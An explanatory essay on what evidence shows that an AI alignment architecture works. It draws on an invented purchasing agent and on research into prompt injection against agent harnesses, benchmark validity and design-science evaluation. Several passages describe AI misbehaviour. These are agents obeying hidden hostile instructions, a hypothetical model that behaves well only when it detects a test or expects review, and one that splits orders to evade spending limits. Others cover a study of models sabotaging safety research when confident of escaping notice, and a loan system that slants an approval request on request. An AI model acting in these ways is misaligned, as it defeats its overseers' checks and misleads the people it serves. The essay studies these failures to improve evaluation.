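# What counts as evidence that an alignment architecture works

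## What an alignment architecture is and what "it works" can mean

An alignment architecture is a design for a whole AI system, not only its model, meant to keep the system's behaviour in line with what people intend. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text, then trained further to follow instructions. The rest of the system includes ordinary software, rules, checks, records and people who make some of the decisions. Engineers call the software around the model a scaffold or a harness. It passes documents and tool results to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and stores whatever the system keeps between sessions.

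A training method changes only the model, not the rest of the system. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, adjusts a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) until it produces answers that people rate highly. A company can then put the resulting model into any system it likes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction, between techniques for developing safer models and techniques for monitoring and control during use, such as content filters and human oversight. Training methods and architectures can be combined, since an architecture can include a safety-trained model as one of its parts.

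Published architectures intervene in different places. *HADA* (2025) strictly separates decision-making agents from the tools that carry out actions. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) uses repeated random simulation to estimate how likely a decision policy is to break a constraint. It then uses that estimate to determine which actions the system may carry out, without changing the model's internals. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) covers only agents' actions and describes itself as "a necessary layer, not a sufficient one", because someone still has to align the model.

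### A purchasing agent

For example, a company might let an AI agent buy its supplies. Staff send requests in plain language. A language model reads each request, the stock records and the suppliers' messages, and proposes an order with an item, a quantity, a supplier and a price. A short conventional program, the rule checker, then blocks any order that is above €20,000 or goes to a supplier outside the company's approved list. Of the orders that pass, those above €5,000 go to a purchasing manager, who approves or rejects them, and the rest go straight to the supplier. A log records every request, proposal, check, decision and order.

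The example above is invented, but designs like it are common. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), for instance, recommends a layer that filters, vetoes, escalates and records an agent's actions before they take effect. It argues that developers cannot leave safety to the model or to an instruction in its prompt.

After three months the company reports that the agent works. That sentence can mean at least six things.

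| Claim | What it states | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Engineers can build the design, and it performs its intended functions | A request for paper leads to a proposal, a check, an order and a log entry |
| Rate | Failures of a stated kind occur no more often than a stated rate under stated conditions | On routine office requests, at most 1 order in 1,000 is for something nobody wanted |
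| Guarantee | A stated failure cannot occur while stated assumptions hold | No order reaches an unlisted supplier, provided that every order passes through the checker and the list is correct |
| Attribution | The architecture, and not the underlying model or an easy setting, causes the good behaviour | Without the checker and the manager, more bad orders would go out |
| Disposition | The system would behave well for the right reasons, including when nobody is testing it | The model proposes sound orders even where it has grounds to expect that nobody will look |
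| Transfer | The result holds for other models, users, tasks or levels of capability | The record stays as good with next year's model, or with laboratory chemicals in the catalogue |

Feasibility is the easiest of these to establish, but it tells us little about the failure rate. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 128 harmless tasks in a closed test environment, each with a hostile instruction hidden in a document, message or settings file that the agent would encounter. They ran every task three times on each of 14 combinations of model and harness. Another language model judged from the full record whether the agent had finished the user's task and whether the attack had succeeded. Across the combinations, agents finished 75.0% to 97.6% of tasks, and attacks succeeded in 12.6% to 80.9% of runs. Kimi K2.6 in the OpenClaw harness finished 97.1% of tasks, but attacks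 on it succeeded in 80.9% of runs. A demonstration on documents without hostile instructions would have shown only the first figure. Noticing the danger did not reliably prevent it either. In the same harness, GLM-5.2 pointed out a concrete risk in 92.2% of runs and the attack succeeded in 54.7%, so both happened in at least 46.9% of runs.

A guarantee can hold while the rate claim fails. Suppose the model orders forty office chairs from a listed supplier for €4,000 when the request was for four. No rule forbids the order and no manager sees it. Or suppose the model splits a €24,000 purchase into five orders of €4,800. The company has then spent more than its limit without anyone's approval, but no single order exceeded €20,000. Conversely, a system with no checker has a perfect record but no guarantee if its model has never proposed an unlisted supplier.

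A low failure rate in the full purchasing agent doesn't show what caused it. If the log shows that the checker blocked nothing and the manager rejected nothing, the rate is real, but the model may have avoided failures without their help, or the requests may have been easy. Engineers can test the checker's contribution with an ablation, replaying the same requests in simulation without it and comparing the results. In *Position*, a paper on standards of evidence in research on misaligned models, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a model does, what effects this has and why it happens. They ask for interventions and tests of rival explanations before anyone makes claims about why. Earlier researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. Gupta and colleagues instead trained a small model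 on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and their scoring still counted 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned. Without that comparison, an experimenter would credit the harmful content with an effect that unusual training data can partly produce without it. Similarly, a designer who never tests the agent without the checker may credit the checker with a low failure rate it didn't cause.

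Disposition is harder to establish, because good conduct in every observed case fits more than one explanation. A model might steer business to a favoured supplier only on orders below €5,000, which the manager never checks, so every order the manager reviewed would be sound. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes the general point that outputs under sampled conditions do not uniquely identify the dispositions behind them. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute faced this problem in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), where they placed models in simulated work as a research assistant at an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They reported initial evidence against such a propensity in a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but added that they might have missed a model that had it, since such a model might act only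 when highly confident of escaping notice. More ordinarily, a model with a good disposition can perform badly, for example by pursuing the company's interests throughout but misreading "box of 12" as a single item every week.

Results from *HarnessRisk* suggest that safety transfers poorly between harnesses. On the same cases, GLM-5.2 carried out the hidden instruction in 54.7% of runs in the OpenClaw harness, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot. The ranking of models also changed, with MiniMax M3 safer than GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw but less safe in Nanobot. Safety is no more predictable when the model changes and the harness stays the same. In *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, two models each passed 97.2% of ordinary tasks in the same harness, but the success rates of attacks on them differed by 39.3 percentage points. A company can therefore infer little about a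 replacement model's safety from the fact that it is as capable as the old one.

### Four levels of evidence, and B = f(M, S, C)

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses the common structure of these results in general form as B = f(M, S, C). B is the behaviour of the deployed system, M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding (prompt, memory, document retrieval, user interface and tools), and C is the context (users, kind of task and oversight arrangements). *Boiling the Frog* (2026), another safety benchmark, uses nearly the same division into model, harness and environment.

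Evidence can come from four levels, each covering more of the system than the last. At the model level, researchers examine how training has changed the weights. At the response level, they give the model fixed inputs and score the outputs, for instance 500 written purchase requests and the order the model proposes for each. An audit in the same paper found that most benchmarks work at this level. At the interaction level, a buyer and the agent exchange several messages, and the evaluator can see whether the agent asks which printer the toner is for. The deployment level is the agent at work in the purchasing department, with real permissions, real deadlines and a manager who may have sixty approvals waiting.

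Vishwarupe and colleagues then argue that no test of M alone can identify B. They imagine two clinics that use a model with identical weights. The first passes each patient's question to the model and returns the first answer. The second wraps the model in software that makes it collect the patient's history, medication and allergies before it recommends anything. When a patient asks about a drug interaction, the first system answers the question as asked, while the second waits until it has the missing facts. A test that examines only the weights gives the same result for both systems, so no rule can correctly infer both behaviors from that result. In statistical terms, the data do not identify the quantity. The argument needs only one such pair of systems, and the purchasing agent's model with and without its checker is another.

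An evaluator can address this problem by holding S and C fixed at the values they will have in use, or by showing that they make no difference. The first option amounts to testing the system. The second requires empirical evidence, because logic alone does not determine how large the differences are.

The paper's own experiment tests only a small sample of them. The researchers took three models and four system prompts (standing instructions that the user does not see), collected 180 transcripts on medical, legal and technical questions, and had two people score them without knowing which prompt had produced each one. One score, from 0 to 2, measured how much an answer helps the user check it. A prompt that asked for confidence levels and stated assumptions raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under every prompt. Llama 4 Scout scored 1.25 with the plain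 prompt and 0.50 with the one meant to help. Each average comes from twelve transcripts, and only the prompt varied, so the experiment covers a small part of S and none of C. But it does show that the effect of a scaffold can depend on the model inside it.

A much larger experiment found smaller effects on average. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, first with direct questions and then inside three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. Two of the scaffolds changed the pooled score by less than two percentage points. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate calls to the model and then merges the replies, lowered it by 7.3 points. The average concealed changes in opposite directions. On questions that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, the splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8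 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Some of this is an artefact, because the splitting step often dropped the multiple-choice options, so the model was answering a different kind of question.

These pooled effects look small next to the range of 12.6% to 54.7% for one model in *HarnessRisk*, probably because the tests differ in kind. Gringras's benchmarks require written answers, which a scaffold has limited influence on. *HarnessRisk* scores actions, and the harness determines which actions are available and what hostile text reaches the model. *HarnessRisk* is therefore more relevant to an agent that spends money.

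Vishwarupe and colleagues derive from this the rule that evidence from one level is sufficient for claims at that level and gives only an upper bound for claims at higher levels. The first half is sound as guidance for writing. The second half is wrong if it refers to scores, because a better scaffold took Claude far above the plain prompt, which was their response-level baseline. An architecture is meant to raise a system above its bare model. For example, a purchasing agent can be built so that it never buys from an unlisted supplier, even if its model proposes one once in fifty orders.

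### Likelihood ratios and severe tests

Whatever the level, a result supports a claim only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival, and it converts the odds before the test into the odds after it:

posterior odds = prior odds × Pr(result | H₁) / Pr(result | H₀)

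Suppose the purchasing agent places unwanted orders at a rate of either 0.1% (H₁) or 1% (H₀). Engineers run 300 test requests, independent of one another and typical of real ones, and find no unwanted orders. The probability of this result is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%, under H₁ and 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, under H₀, a ratio of about 15. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 94%, and someone who started with odds of 4 to 1 against the lower rate should now give it about 79%. Twenty requests with no unwanted orders would have given a ratio of 1.2, which is almost no evidence.

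Now take a different rival: a model that places unwanted orders on 1% of requests unless it recognises a test, and that recognises nine tests out of ten. Its failure rate during testing is 0.1%, the same as the good system's. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, whether testing produces 300 clean requests or 300,000. Data that strongly support the rate claim against the earlier rival give no support for it against this one. Souly and colleagues reported this difficulty.

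A likelihood ratio compares two named hypotheses and leaves out every other possibility. The idea of a severe test addresses that limitation. Karl Popper held that a scientific claim earns its standing by surviving serious attempts to refute it, and the philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed this idea for statistics. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) states that data warrant a hypothesis only if they agree with it and if the hypothesis would very probably not have passed the test so well were it false. In an example she takes from her opponents, one white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black. The observation therefore gives infinitely strong relative support to the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white, even though it does almost nothing to rule out 30% or 60%.

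The purchasing agent's 300 clean requests have the same weakness. If the true rate were 0.3%, a rate that neither hypothesis covered, a clean run would still happen 41% of the time. How severe the test is depends on the exact claim. The claim that the rate is below 1% has passed a fairly severe test, because at a rate of 1% or more the run would have had at least a 95% chance of exposing a failure. For the claim that the rate is below 0.1%, that chance could be as low as 26%, and the engineers would need about 3,000 clean requests to raise the minimum to 95%.

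Mayo's other complaint is about selection. Suppose the engineers repeat the 300-request test ten times and publish only a clean run. If the true rate is 1%, they will have at least one clean run to publish about 40% of the time, and that run will still show a ratio of 15. A defender of likelihood ratios can correctly reply that the formula should use the event "at least one clean run in ten", which lowers the ratio to about 2.5. But readers can make that correction only if they know about the other nine runs. The two schools disagree about whether the procedure behind a result still matters once the data are in. On either view, anyone judging a published architecture needs a full account of what the developers tried.

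### Showing that a failure is absent

One success is enough to show that an agent has an ability, such as turning a vague request for "something to keep the samples cold" into a sensible order for a laboratory freezer. A claim that the agent never does something covers every request, supplier message and stock record it could ever meet, so one counterexample refutes the claim and no number of clean cases proves it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, treats this asymmetry as one of two that separate safety research from the rest of AI. The other is that safety depends on the worst cases, not the average. Navaie concludes that no finite set of tests can provide comprehensive assurance, because the possible inputs to a capable system are effectively unlimited.

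Grave failures must be kept very rare, and the lower the target rate, the more testing it takes to support it. Navaie cites commercial aviation's design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. Navaie offers the figure only as an analogy, because AI lacks the base rates and stable conditions that would make it meaningful.

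A test can also find no failures because it was not thorough. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating the results of dangerous-capability tests as lower bounds, since an untried prompt or scaffold might bring out more. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), tests at the time could not in general rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Mayo (2004) argued that a test indicates that an error is absent only if it would very probably have detected the error if it were present. An evaluator can measure this probability of detection by planting faults. If the people who review the purchasing agent's test log catch only 60 of 100 bad orders inserted on purpose, a test of 300 requests that found no failures would have had an 84% chance of detecting a 1% failure rate, compared with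 95% if the reviewers caught every bad order.

Some absences are easier to establish. The approved list is finite, the checker is a short program, and if every order must pass through it, an engineer can examine all the paths by which an order might leave. It is then possible to prove that no order goes to an unlisted supplier, under assumptions that can be written down and inspected. The same method can't prove that no order is foolish, because the checker receives only a supplier's name and a total, which don't show whether an order for forty chairs was needed.

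## Design-science evaluation: building and demonstrating the system

The evidence for several published architectures is simpler than a proof or a measured failure rate. Their designers build the system, or specify it in detail, and show how it handles a few cases. They cite a method called design science research, which comes from the study of information systems in business. It gives researchers an accepted procedure for turning a practical problem into a design and reporting what they learned.

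In *Design Science in Information Systems Research*, Hevner, March and colleagues (2004) distinguish behavioural scientists, who look for true theories about how people and organisations act, from design scientists, who try to create useful artefacts. An artefact can be a vocabulary for describing a problem, a model of the problem, a method for solving it or a working system, which they call an instantiation. A purchasing agent in use is an instantiation, while the practice of sending orders above €5,000 to a manager is a method that another company could adopt without any of the same software.

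Building a system that automates a process is itself evidence, because it shows that the process can be automated. Hevner and colleagues call this "proof by construction". They consider it a significant research result only if there was serious doubt about whether the system could be built and how well it would perform. Both were unknown before the first expert system (a program that applies a specialist's rules to new cases). Few engineers now doubt that a language model can turn a request for paper into an order, so they would learn little from another demonstration.

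### Six activities and what they produce

Peffers, Tuunanen and colleagues (2008), in *A Design Science Research Methodology for Information Systems Research*, combined earlier accounts of the method into six activities.

| Activity | What it produces | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problem identification and motivation | A defined problem and a reason to solve it | Staff wait nine days for routine supplies |
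| Objectives for a solution | Standards for the solution, in numbers or in words | Routine orders leave within a day, and none goes to an unlisted supplier |
| Design and development | The artefact | The model, rule checker, approval step and log |
| Demonstration | At least one instance of the problem, solved with the artefact | The agent orders paper for one office |
| Evaluation | A comparison of observed results with the objectives | A month of order times and suppliers, set against the two standards |
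| Communication | An account of the problem, the artefact and its effectiveness | A published paper |

Designers can start at almost any step in this sequence, for example with a tool built for another purpose. After evaluation, they either return to development or publish and leave further improvements to later projects.

A demonstration needs only one instance of the problem. An evaluation needs observations and a comparison with the objectives, but Peffers and colleagues leave its form open and set no minimum amount of evidence. It may use output figures, satisfaction surveys, client feedback, simulations or a logical proof, so a team can complete it with a year of field measurements or an afternoon of reading logs. The designers also choose the objectives. If the purchasing agent's objectives cover speed and approved suppliers but omit unwanted orders, an agent that orders forty chairs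 instead of four meets them all, provided it orders within the hour from an approved supplier.

One of Peffers and colleagues' example projects included a modest field evaluation. The project supported CATCH, a method for assessing a community's health from more than 250 indicators. Collecting the data by hand was slow, so researchers built a data warehouse, a central database that combines records from many sources. They put a full version into use in Miami-Dade County, Florida, checked its automatically generated report by hand, and found only minor problems. The data were real, and the manual check supplied a correct answer that didn't depend on the system, so it would probably have exposed the error if the warehouse had combined the records wrongly. The check is evidence that the report was accurate, but it can't show whether the county made better health policy as a result.

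### Purpose, setting and novelty

Design scientists classify evaluations by purpose and by setting. A formative evaluation is done to find ways to improve a design, and a summative one to judge whether the design meets expectations. An artificial evaluation takes place under invented or simplified conditions, such as a simulation or a laboratory experiment. In a naturalistic evaluation, real users work with the real system on their own tasks.

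An evaluation's purpose and setting vary independently. When engineers run made-up purchase requests and fix the faults they find, the evaluation is formative and artificial. If two buyers try the agent on their own requests for a week and report what confused them, it is formative and naturalistic. A fixed set of test requests with a pass mark agreed beforehand is summative and artificial, and an audit of six months of ordinary purchasing is summative and naturalistic.

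In an artificial setting, evaluators can change one part of the system, hold everything else constant and see whether that part makes the difference. A naturalistic setting lets them see whether the system works amid the complications of a real organisation, but makes causes harder to separate. If the company replaces its stock software in the same month that it introduces the purchasing agent, a fall in unwanted orders could be due to either change.

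How much evaluation a design needs also depends on how new it is. Gregor and Hevner (2013), in *Positioning and Presenting Design Science Research for Maximum Impact*, accept that a proof of concept may be enough for a very novel artefact. They expect convincing evidence that a new solution to a known problem improves on existing ones. They classified 13 design papers from a leading journal and found ten new solutions to known problems, three adaptations of known solutions to new problems and no pure inventions. The allowance for very novel artefacts will therefore seldom apply. It is hard to claim for an architecture that oversees lending or purchasing, because researchers can compare the architecture with the auditors, approval limits and complaints departments that banks and companies already have.

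Hevner and colleagues similarly limit the use of scenarios written to demonstrate an artefact's usefulness. They class these as descriptive evaluation and reserve them for especially innovative artefacts that researchers may have no other feasible way to evaluate.

### HADA: a loan system tested with scripted conversations

*HADA* follows the six activities closely. Its setting is a retail bank that decides on short-term loans with a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a sequence of simple tests on the applicant's data. The designers surrounded this model with language-model agents, one for each human role: chief credit officer, business manager, data scientist, audit manager, ethics manager and customer. A controller agent passes each plain-language request to the appropriate agent. The designers set six objectives:

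1. Everyone from executives to engineers can restate targets in conversation, and the system automatically translates quarterly targets into daily settings.
2. Algorithms follow both business targets and ethical values, with an audit trail from each value to the actions it governs.
3. The architecture separates strategy, coordination and execution, and provides ways to restrain a system that deviates.
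4. A repeatable method reconciles the goals of different people at yearly, quarterly and daily intervals.
5. The system supports thousands of agents and algorithms, and carries a policy change into production within hours without losing audit trails or the ability to reverse it safely.
6. Nothing depends on a particular language model, agent framework or coordination tool.

They trained the decision tree on a public dataset of 614 anonymised loan applications with 13 attributes, and added each applicant's ZIP code, which correlates strongly with local income. In three workshops, specialists in credit risk, compliance and data science checked the list of roles and permissions.

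The evaluation consisted of scripted walkthroughs and an inspection of the logs. The paper gives the number of dialogues between people and the system as five, but prints six. The designers also derived 36 simulated dialogues from their own user stories and business requirements, with models playing six stakeholders. The loan model was the only fully operational decision tool. The scripts included two deliberate misalignments: a change in the bank's business target that left the existing model aimed at the old one, and the use of ZIP codes.

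The ZIP-code case begins when a business manager tells the system to minimise credit risk instead of pursuing new customers. The system opens a ticket for the data science team. A data scientist returns with version 1.1 of the loan model, which uses ZIP codes, and reports that it lowers expected credit losses. The data scientist asks the system to emphasise this gain in the approval request so that the manager will sign sooner, and it does. In the request, the system also offers further manual checks but does not warn about discrimination, even though ZIP codes can be proxies for income or demographic group. The manager approves immediate deployment. A customer then applies for $14,000 to replace a car and gets the loan.

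The problem surfaces only when a customer reads the paperwork, notices the ZIP code and complains. The bank's catalogue of sensitive attributes includes gender, religion, age and ethnic origin, but not ZIP codes. The system opens an ethics ticket and sends the complaint to the ethics manager, who agrees to add ZIP codes to the catalogue and remove them from the model.

The abstract presents this case as evidence that people using the architecture can "detect and correct bias". The walkthrough gives some support for correction, because it would have exposed a fault if the controller had misrouted the complaint or the catalogue had rejected a new entry. It gives almost no support for detection, because the script included a complaint whether or not the architecture could recognise a questionable feature. The likelihood ratio, as described in the previous section, is therefore about 1. The catalogue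 was the only component that might have caught the feature before approval, and it had no entry for it. The dialogues also don't test an attribute that was already listed. The system reads back the customer's gender during the loan application, but the script doesn't show whether the model uses it or whether anyone has reviewed that use.

The designers had a working prototype and a dataset, so they could have run a better test. They could have submitted forty new features for approval, twenty of them known proxies for protected characteristics, and counted how many of each kind the system flagged. This evaluation would still have been artificial, but the architecture could have failed it.

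### Claims and concessions in HADA

The abstract of *HADA* reports "100 % fulfilment" in a matrix of stakeholders and objectives, but the matrix does not appear in the paper. The abstract also claims empirical evidence that such agents can improve accuracy, transparency and ethical compliance "in real-world decision pipelines". However, the paper gives no accuracy figure for either version of the loan model, and the pipeline was a test environment with public data and scripted users.

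The designers are more cautious in the body of the paper, where they call the evaluation formative and lightweight. They concede that scripted scenarios and a dataset from a single domain limit how far the results generalise. They also concede that they tested only two dimensions of alignment, and say the system still needs stress tests, more extensive alignment testing and a study of users' experience under real conditions.

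These concessions are hard to reconcile with complete fulfilment of the objectives. One objective was to support thousands of agents and algorithms, but the argument that the system can do so rests on the capacity of the communication protocols and software containers. Another was to translate business targets into daily settings automatically. In the dialogue, however, the system opens a ticket and a data scientist builds the new model, and the designers list automated alignment between changed targets and tools as future research. The printed dialogues also don't test whether someone can stop or reverse a deployment. When the ethics manager objects to ZIP codes, the system asks for a retrained model, although the bank could have gone back to version 1.0, which had never used them.

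The evidence supports only one of the six kinds of claim, feasibility, and only in a narrow form. Engineers can connect language-model agents to a loan model, record the loan model's decisions and route a complaint to the person responsible.

The evaluation does not support a claim about how often the system fails. It reports that the loan model consistently gave valid responses, but gives no count of errors or repeated attempts. Even if all 36 simulated dialogues had been free of failures, independent and typical of real use, a system that fails 8% of the time would still have had a 5% chance of producing that result. The dialogues were not typical of real use, because the designers derived them from the tasks they had built the system to perform.

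The designers write that their responsibility matrix guarantees that every call starting a workflow in the bank's service software can be traced to an accountable person. Inspecting the logs can show that this was true of the calls in the test, but to show that no untraceable call can occur, the designers would have to examine every route by which an agent could start a workflow.

Without a comparison, the demonstration cannot show that the ZIP code was removed because of the architecture. A complaint form, a compliance officer and an ordinary ticketing system might have removed it just as quickly. The paper's word "enhance" implies an improvement, but the designers measured no earlier or alternative system.

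The evidence shows almost nothing about disposition, because the scripts gave no agent a reason to conceal anything. They came closest when the data scientist asked the system to emphasise the benefits of ZIP codes, and it complied. The designers didn't test whether the system would pass on a known drawback as readily.

The evaluation also reports no test of transfer to a second language model, another agent framework or a different kind of decision. Hevner and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when conditions change. Researchers who designed distributed databases used to ignore network latency, the delay before data arrive, because it was negligible on slow networks. On faster networks, latency could make up more than 90% of the response time, so designs that ignored it were no longer suitable.

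### Two papers that make narrower claims

Other researchers have used the same method and claimed less. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) presents DAF-AGI, a framework for judging definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It has five scored criteria and an audit of who wrote a definition, who benefits from it and who may change it. DAF-AGI is a written procedure with no software, so it is not an alignment architecture, but its evaluation raises the same problems.

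Aguilera Briones applied the framework to five families of definitions of AGI and to one position that rejects the term, and then to the claim that existing systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim could be certified only under definitions based on task performance. This result might have depended on how the definitions were grouped, so Aguilera Briones regrouped them on a different principle and found the same disagreement. But Aguilera Briones declines to call this a robustness test, because one person devised both groupings and both preserved the distinction that produced the result.

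The paper describes its evaluation as formative and artificial, and as "a plausibility argument, not an empirical validation". It names three missing kinds of evidence: agreement between independent raters, application to cases someone else chose, and adoption by an institution. The same kinds of evidence would be useful for *HADA*. Outsiders could operate the prototype, write misalignments that its designers had not anticipated, and observe whether a bank's staff use it.

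*ANASSA* (Papantoniou and Hilton, 2026) stops at an earlier stage. It specifies a system of AI agents for geographic data in enough detail to guide programmers, with 47 logical roles, defined messages between components, and rules for failure and recovery. The demonstration traces one invented task through the specification. The task includes a mismatch between coordinate systems, which can put the same place at two different points on a map. The trace shows how the system would revise the plan, check policy, validate the result and record what happened.

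They then evaluate the design by analysis, checking whether it covers every requirement, is internally consistent, has a complete path from request to result and avoids dependence on a particular technology. They state that their contribution is "not a performance claim" and leave accuracy, speed, cost and scalability to a later implementation. This kind of analysis can expose a defect, such as a type of failure with no recovery path, before anyone writes code. But it is weaker evidence of feasibility than a prototype, because programmers may later discover that a role is impossible to implement as specified, or that a language model given that role doesn't keep to it.

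### What early evaluation is good for

Defenders of design science can reply that judging a formative evaluation by summative standards is unfair. A formative evaluation is meant to find faults while they are easy to fix, and Peffers and colleagues explicitly allow designers to return from evaluation to development. Demanding a field trial before publication would also keep promising ideas from people who could improve them. Gregor and Hevner cite a 1993 paper in which Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami introduced a method for finding associations in large databases, such as products that customers tend to buy together. They tried it on a supermarket's data but could not yet explain exactly when it would work. Later researchers developed better algorithms and learned more about the method's limits, and by 2012 the paper had close to 12,000 citations.

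This defence is sound, and it suggests a better use for the ZIP-code case. The walkthrough showed that the design lets a data scientist add a feature, and a manager approve it, before anyone responsible for ethics has looked at it. The obvious fix is to require a review of every new feature before deployment, whether or not it is in the catalogue, and then run the case again. Reporting this as a formative result would have been more valuable than claiming that the architecture had met all its objectives.

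The second defence is that usefulness is a legitimate goal. A bank may reasonably want a system that records decisions and directs complaints to the right person, even if nobody knows how often it prevents a bad loan. Gregor and Hevner distinguish validity, meaning that an artefact works and does what its designers intended, from utility, meaning that achieving those goals has value outside the development environment. Evidence of utility has to come from people who have a use for the system. Simulated stakeholders can't provide it, and the three workshops in *HADA* dealt with roles and permissions, before anyone had used the system for real work.

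Utility also depends on whom the researchers ask. After version 1.1 went live, the business manager had a model with lower expected losses and the customer had a new loan. A satisfaction survey that week might have found the system very useful, even though it used a feature that the ethics manager would soon reject. An evaluation of an alignment architecture needs to include the people its decisions can harm, or at least someone with the authority and information to represent them.

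### A field study of the purchasing agent

A summative, naturalistic study of the purchasing agent could support stronger claims. Suppose the company employs human buyers and wants to know whether the agent, with its checker and manager, makes fewer unwanted orders than they do. The company first runs the agent alongside the buyers for a month. The agent proposes orders for real requests, but only the buyers' orders go to suppliers. Engineers compare the two sets of orders, repair the faults they find and then freeze the design, including the model version.

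Before the main study, the company writes down what counts as an unwanted order and how large an improvement would justify the change. The definition covers whole purchases, so splitting an order to stay under a limit counts as a failure. The company also hires evaluators who had no part in building the system.

For six months, after an employee writes a request, a computer randomly assigns it to the agent or to the buyers, so employees can't write simpler requests for one than for the other. Auditors compare every request with the order and the delivered goods, without knowing whether the agent or a buyer placed the order. They also record the delay, the price and the time staff spent on corrections, since a system that avoids mistakes by sending every doubtful request back to its author may be of little use.

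Suppose the company receives 12,000 requests and assigns 6,000 to each route. The buyers place 60 unwanted orders (1%) and the agent places 30 (0.5%). If the requests are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. The uncertainty may be larger, because a single misreading of a supplier's catalogue can cause dozens of unwanted orders.

The evaluators also test the manager by inserting 50 faulty proposals into the ordinary approval queue over the six months, with a block that stops any from reaching a supplier. If the manager rejects 35, the estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 81%. This measures a person working under real time pressure, whereas the complaint in *HADA* was scripted. The evaluators exclude these proposals from the main count of unwanted orders.

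Such a study would show that the system can handle the company's normal workload, and it would support a rate claim for requests like those in the study. Because random assignment makes the two sets of requests comparable, the engineers could also attribute differences in outcomes to the system as a whole. To learn how much the checker contributed, they would need an ablation.

Six months of good results would not rule out rare disasters. If none of the agent's 6,000 requests led to a ruinous purchase, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,000, at 95% confidence. The study also would not support a guarantee, disposition or transfer claim.

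## Benchmarks: from test scores to claims about a whole system

A benchmark can take an afternoon to run, while the field study of the purchasing agent would take six months and a team of auditors. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, so anyone can run it again on another system. GSM8K, for example, contains grade-school arithmetic word problems. A program compares the model's final answers with the correct ones, and the score is the percentage that match.

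To support a claim about a system with a benchmark, researchers pick a property, define it, collect a sample of tasks, choose a scoring rule, compute a score and state what it means. Suppose the company wants evidence that its purchasing agent orders what staff need. Its engineers define a good order as one with the right item, quantity, supplier and price. They write 300 requests, list the acceptable orders for each, and run the agent in a simulation. The agent passes 291 of the 300 tasks, or 97%, and the company announces that the agent is reliable.

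*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) studied how researchers build this chain. Its 29 expert reviewers read 445 papers from leading conferences that each introduced a language model benchmark. Almost every paper had a weakness in at least one link.

### Where the chain can break

The first weak link is the definition. Of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% defined the property they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often have this problem, because researchers disagree about what "harmlessness" means. Agent safety benchmarks are vaguer still. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) examined 80 of them and found that 61% set no explicit requirements for the agent's behaviour. Another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without saying what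 that covers. For the purchasing agent, the definition determines whether splitting a €24,000 purchase into five small orders counts as a failure.

The tasks may also be a poor sample. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks, and more than a quarter included tasks chosen because they were easy to obtain. The reviewers give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will handle awkward ones. Similarly, if the company's engineers take all 300 requests from head office, where staff write clearly and order mostly stationery, the score is weak evidence of how the system will handle the laboratory's requests. Question format also affects scores. Gringras found that switching otherwise identical questions between multiple-choice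 and open-ended formats changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points.

A scoring rule can reward the wrong behaviour. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found an example in R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether recorded actions by agents were unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives it an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. That beats five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. Averaging the success rates on safe and unsafe records would have given the program 0.5, no better than guessing.

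AgentHarm, another benchmark in the same study, gives agents harmful tasks and measures how much of each they complete. A model that tries to do harm and fails therefore counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, but the score doesn't show how often it refused and how often it tried and failed.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is said to measure. Only 53.4% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review offered any evidence of it. Such evidence is usually indirect, because nobody can measure caution or honesty as directly as height. Psychologists had the same difficulty with personality tests, so they compare results across tests. Tests of the same property should rank people similarly (convergent validity), and should agree less with tests of different properties (discriminant validity).

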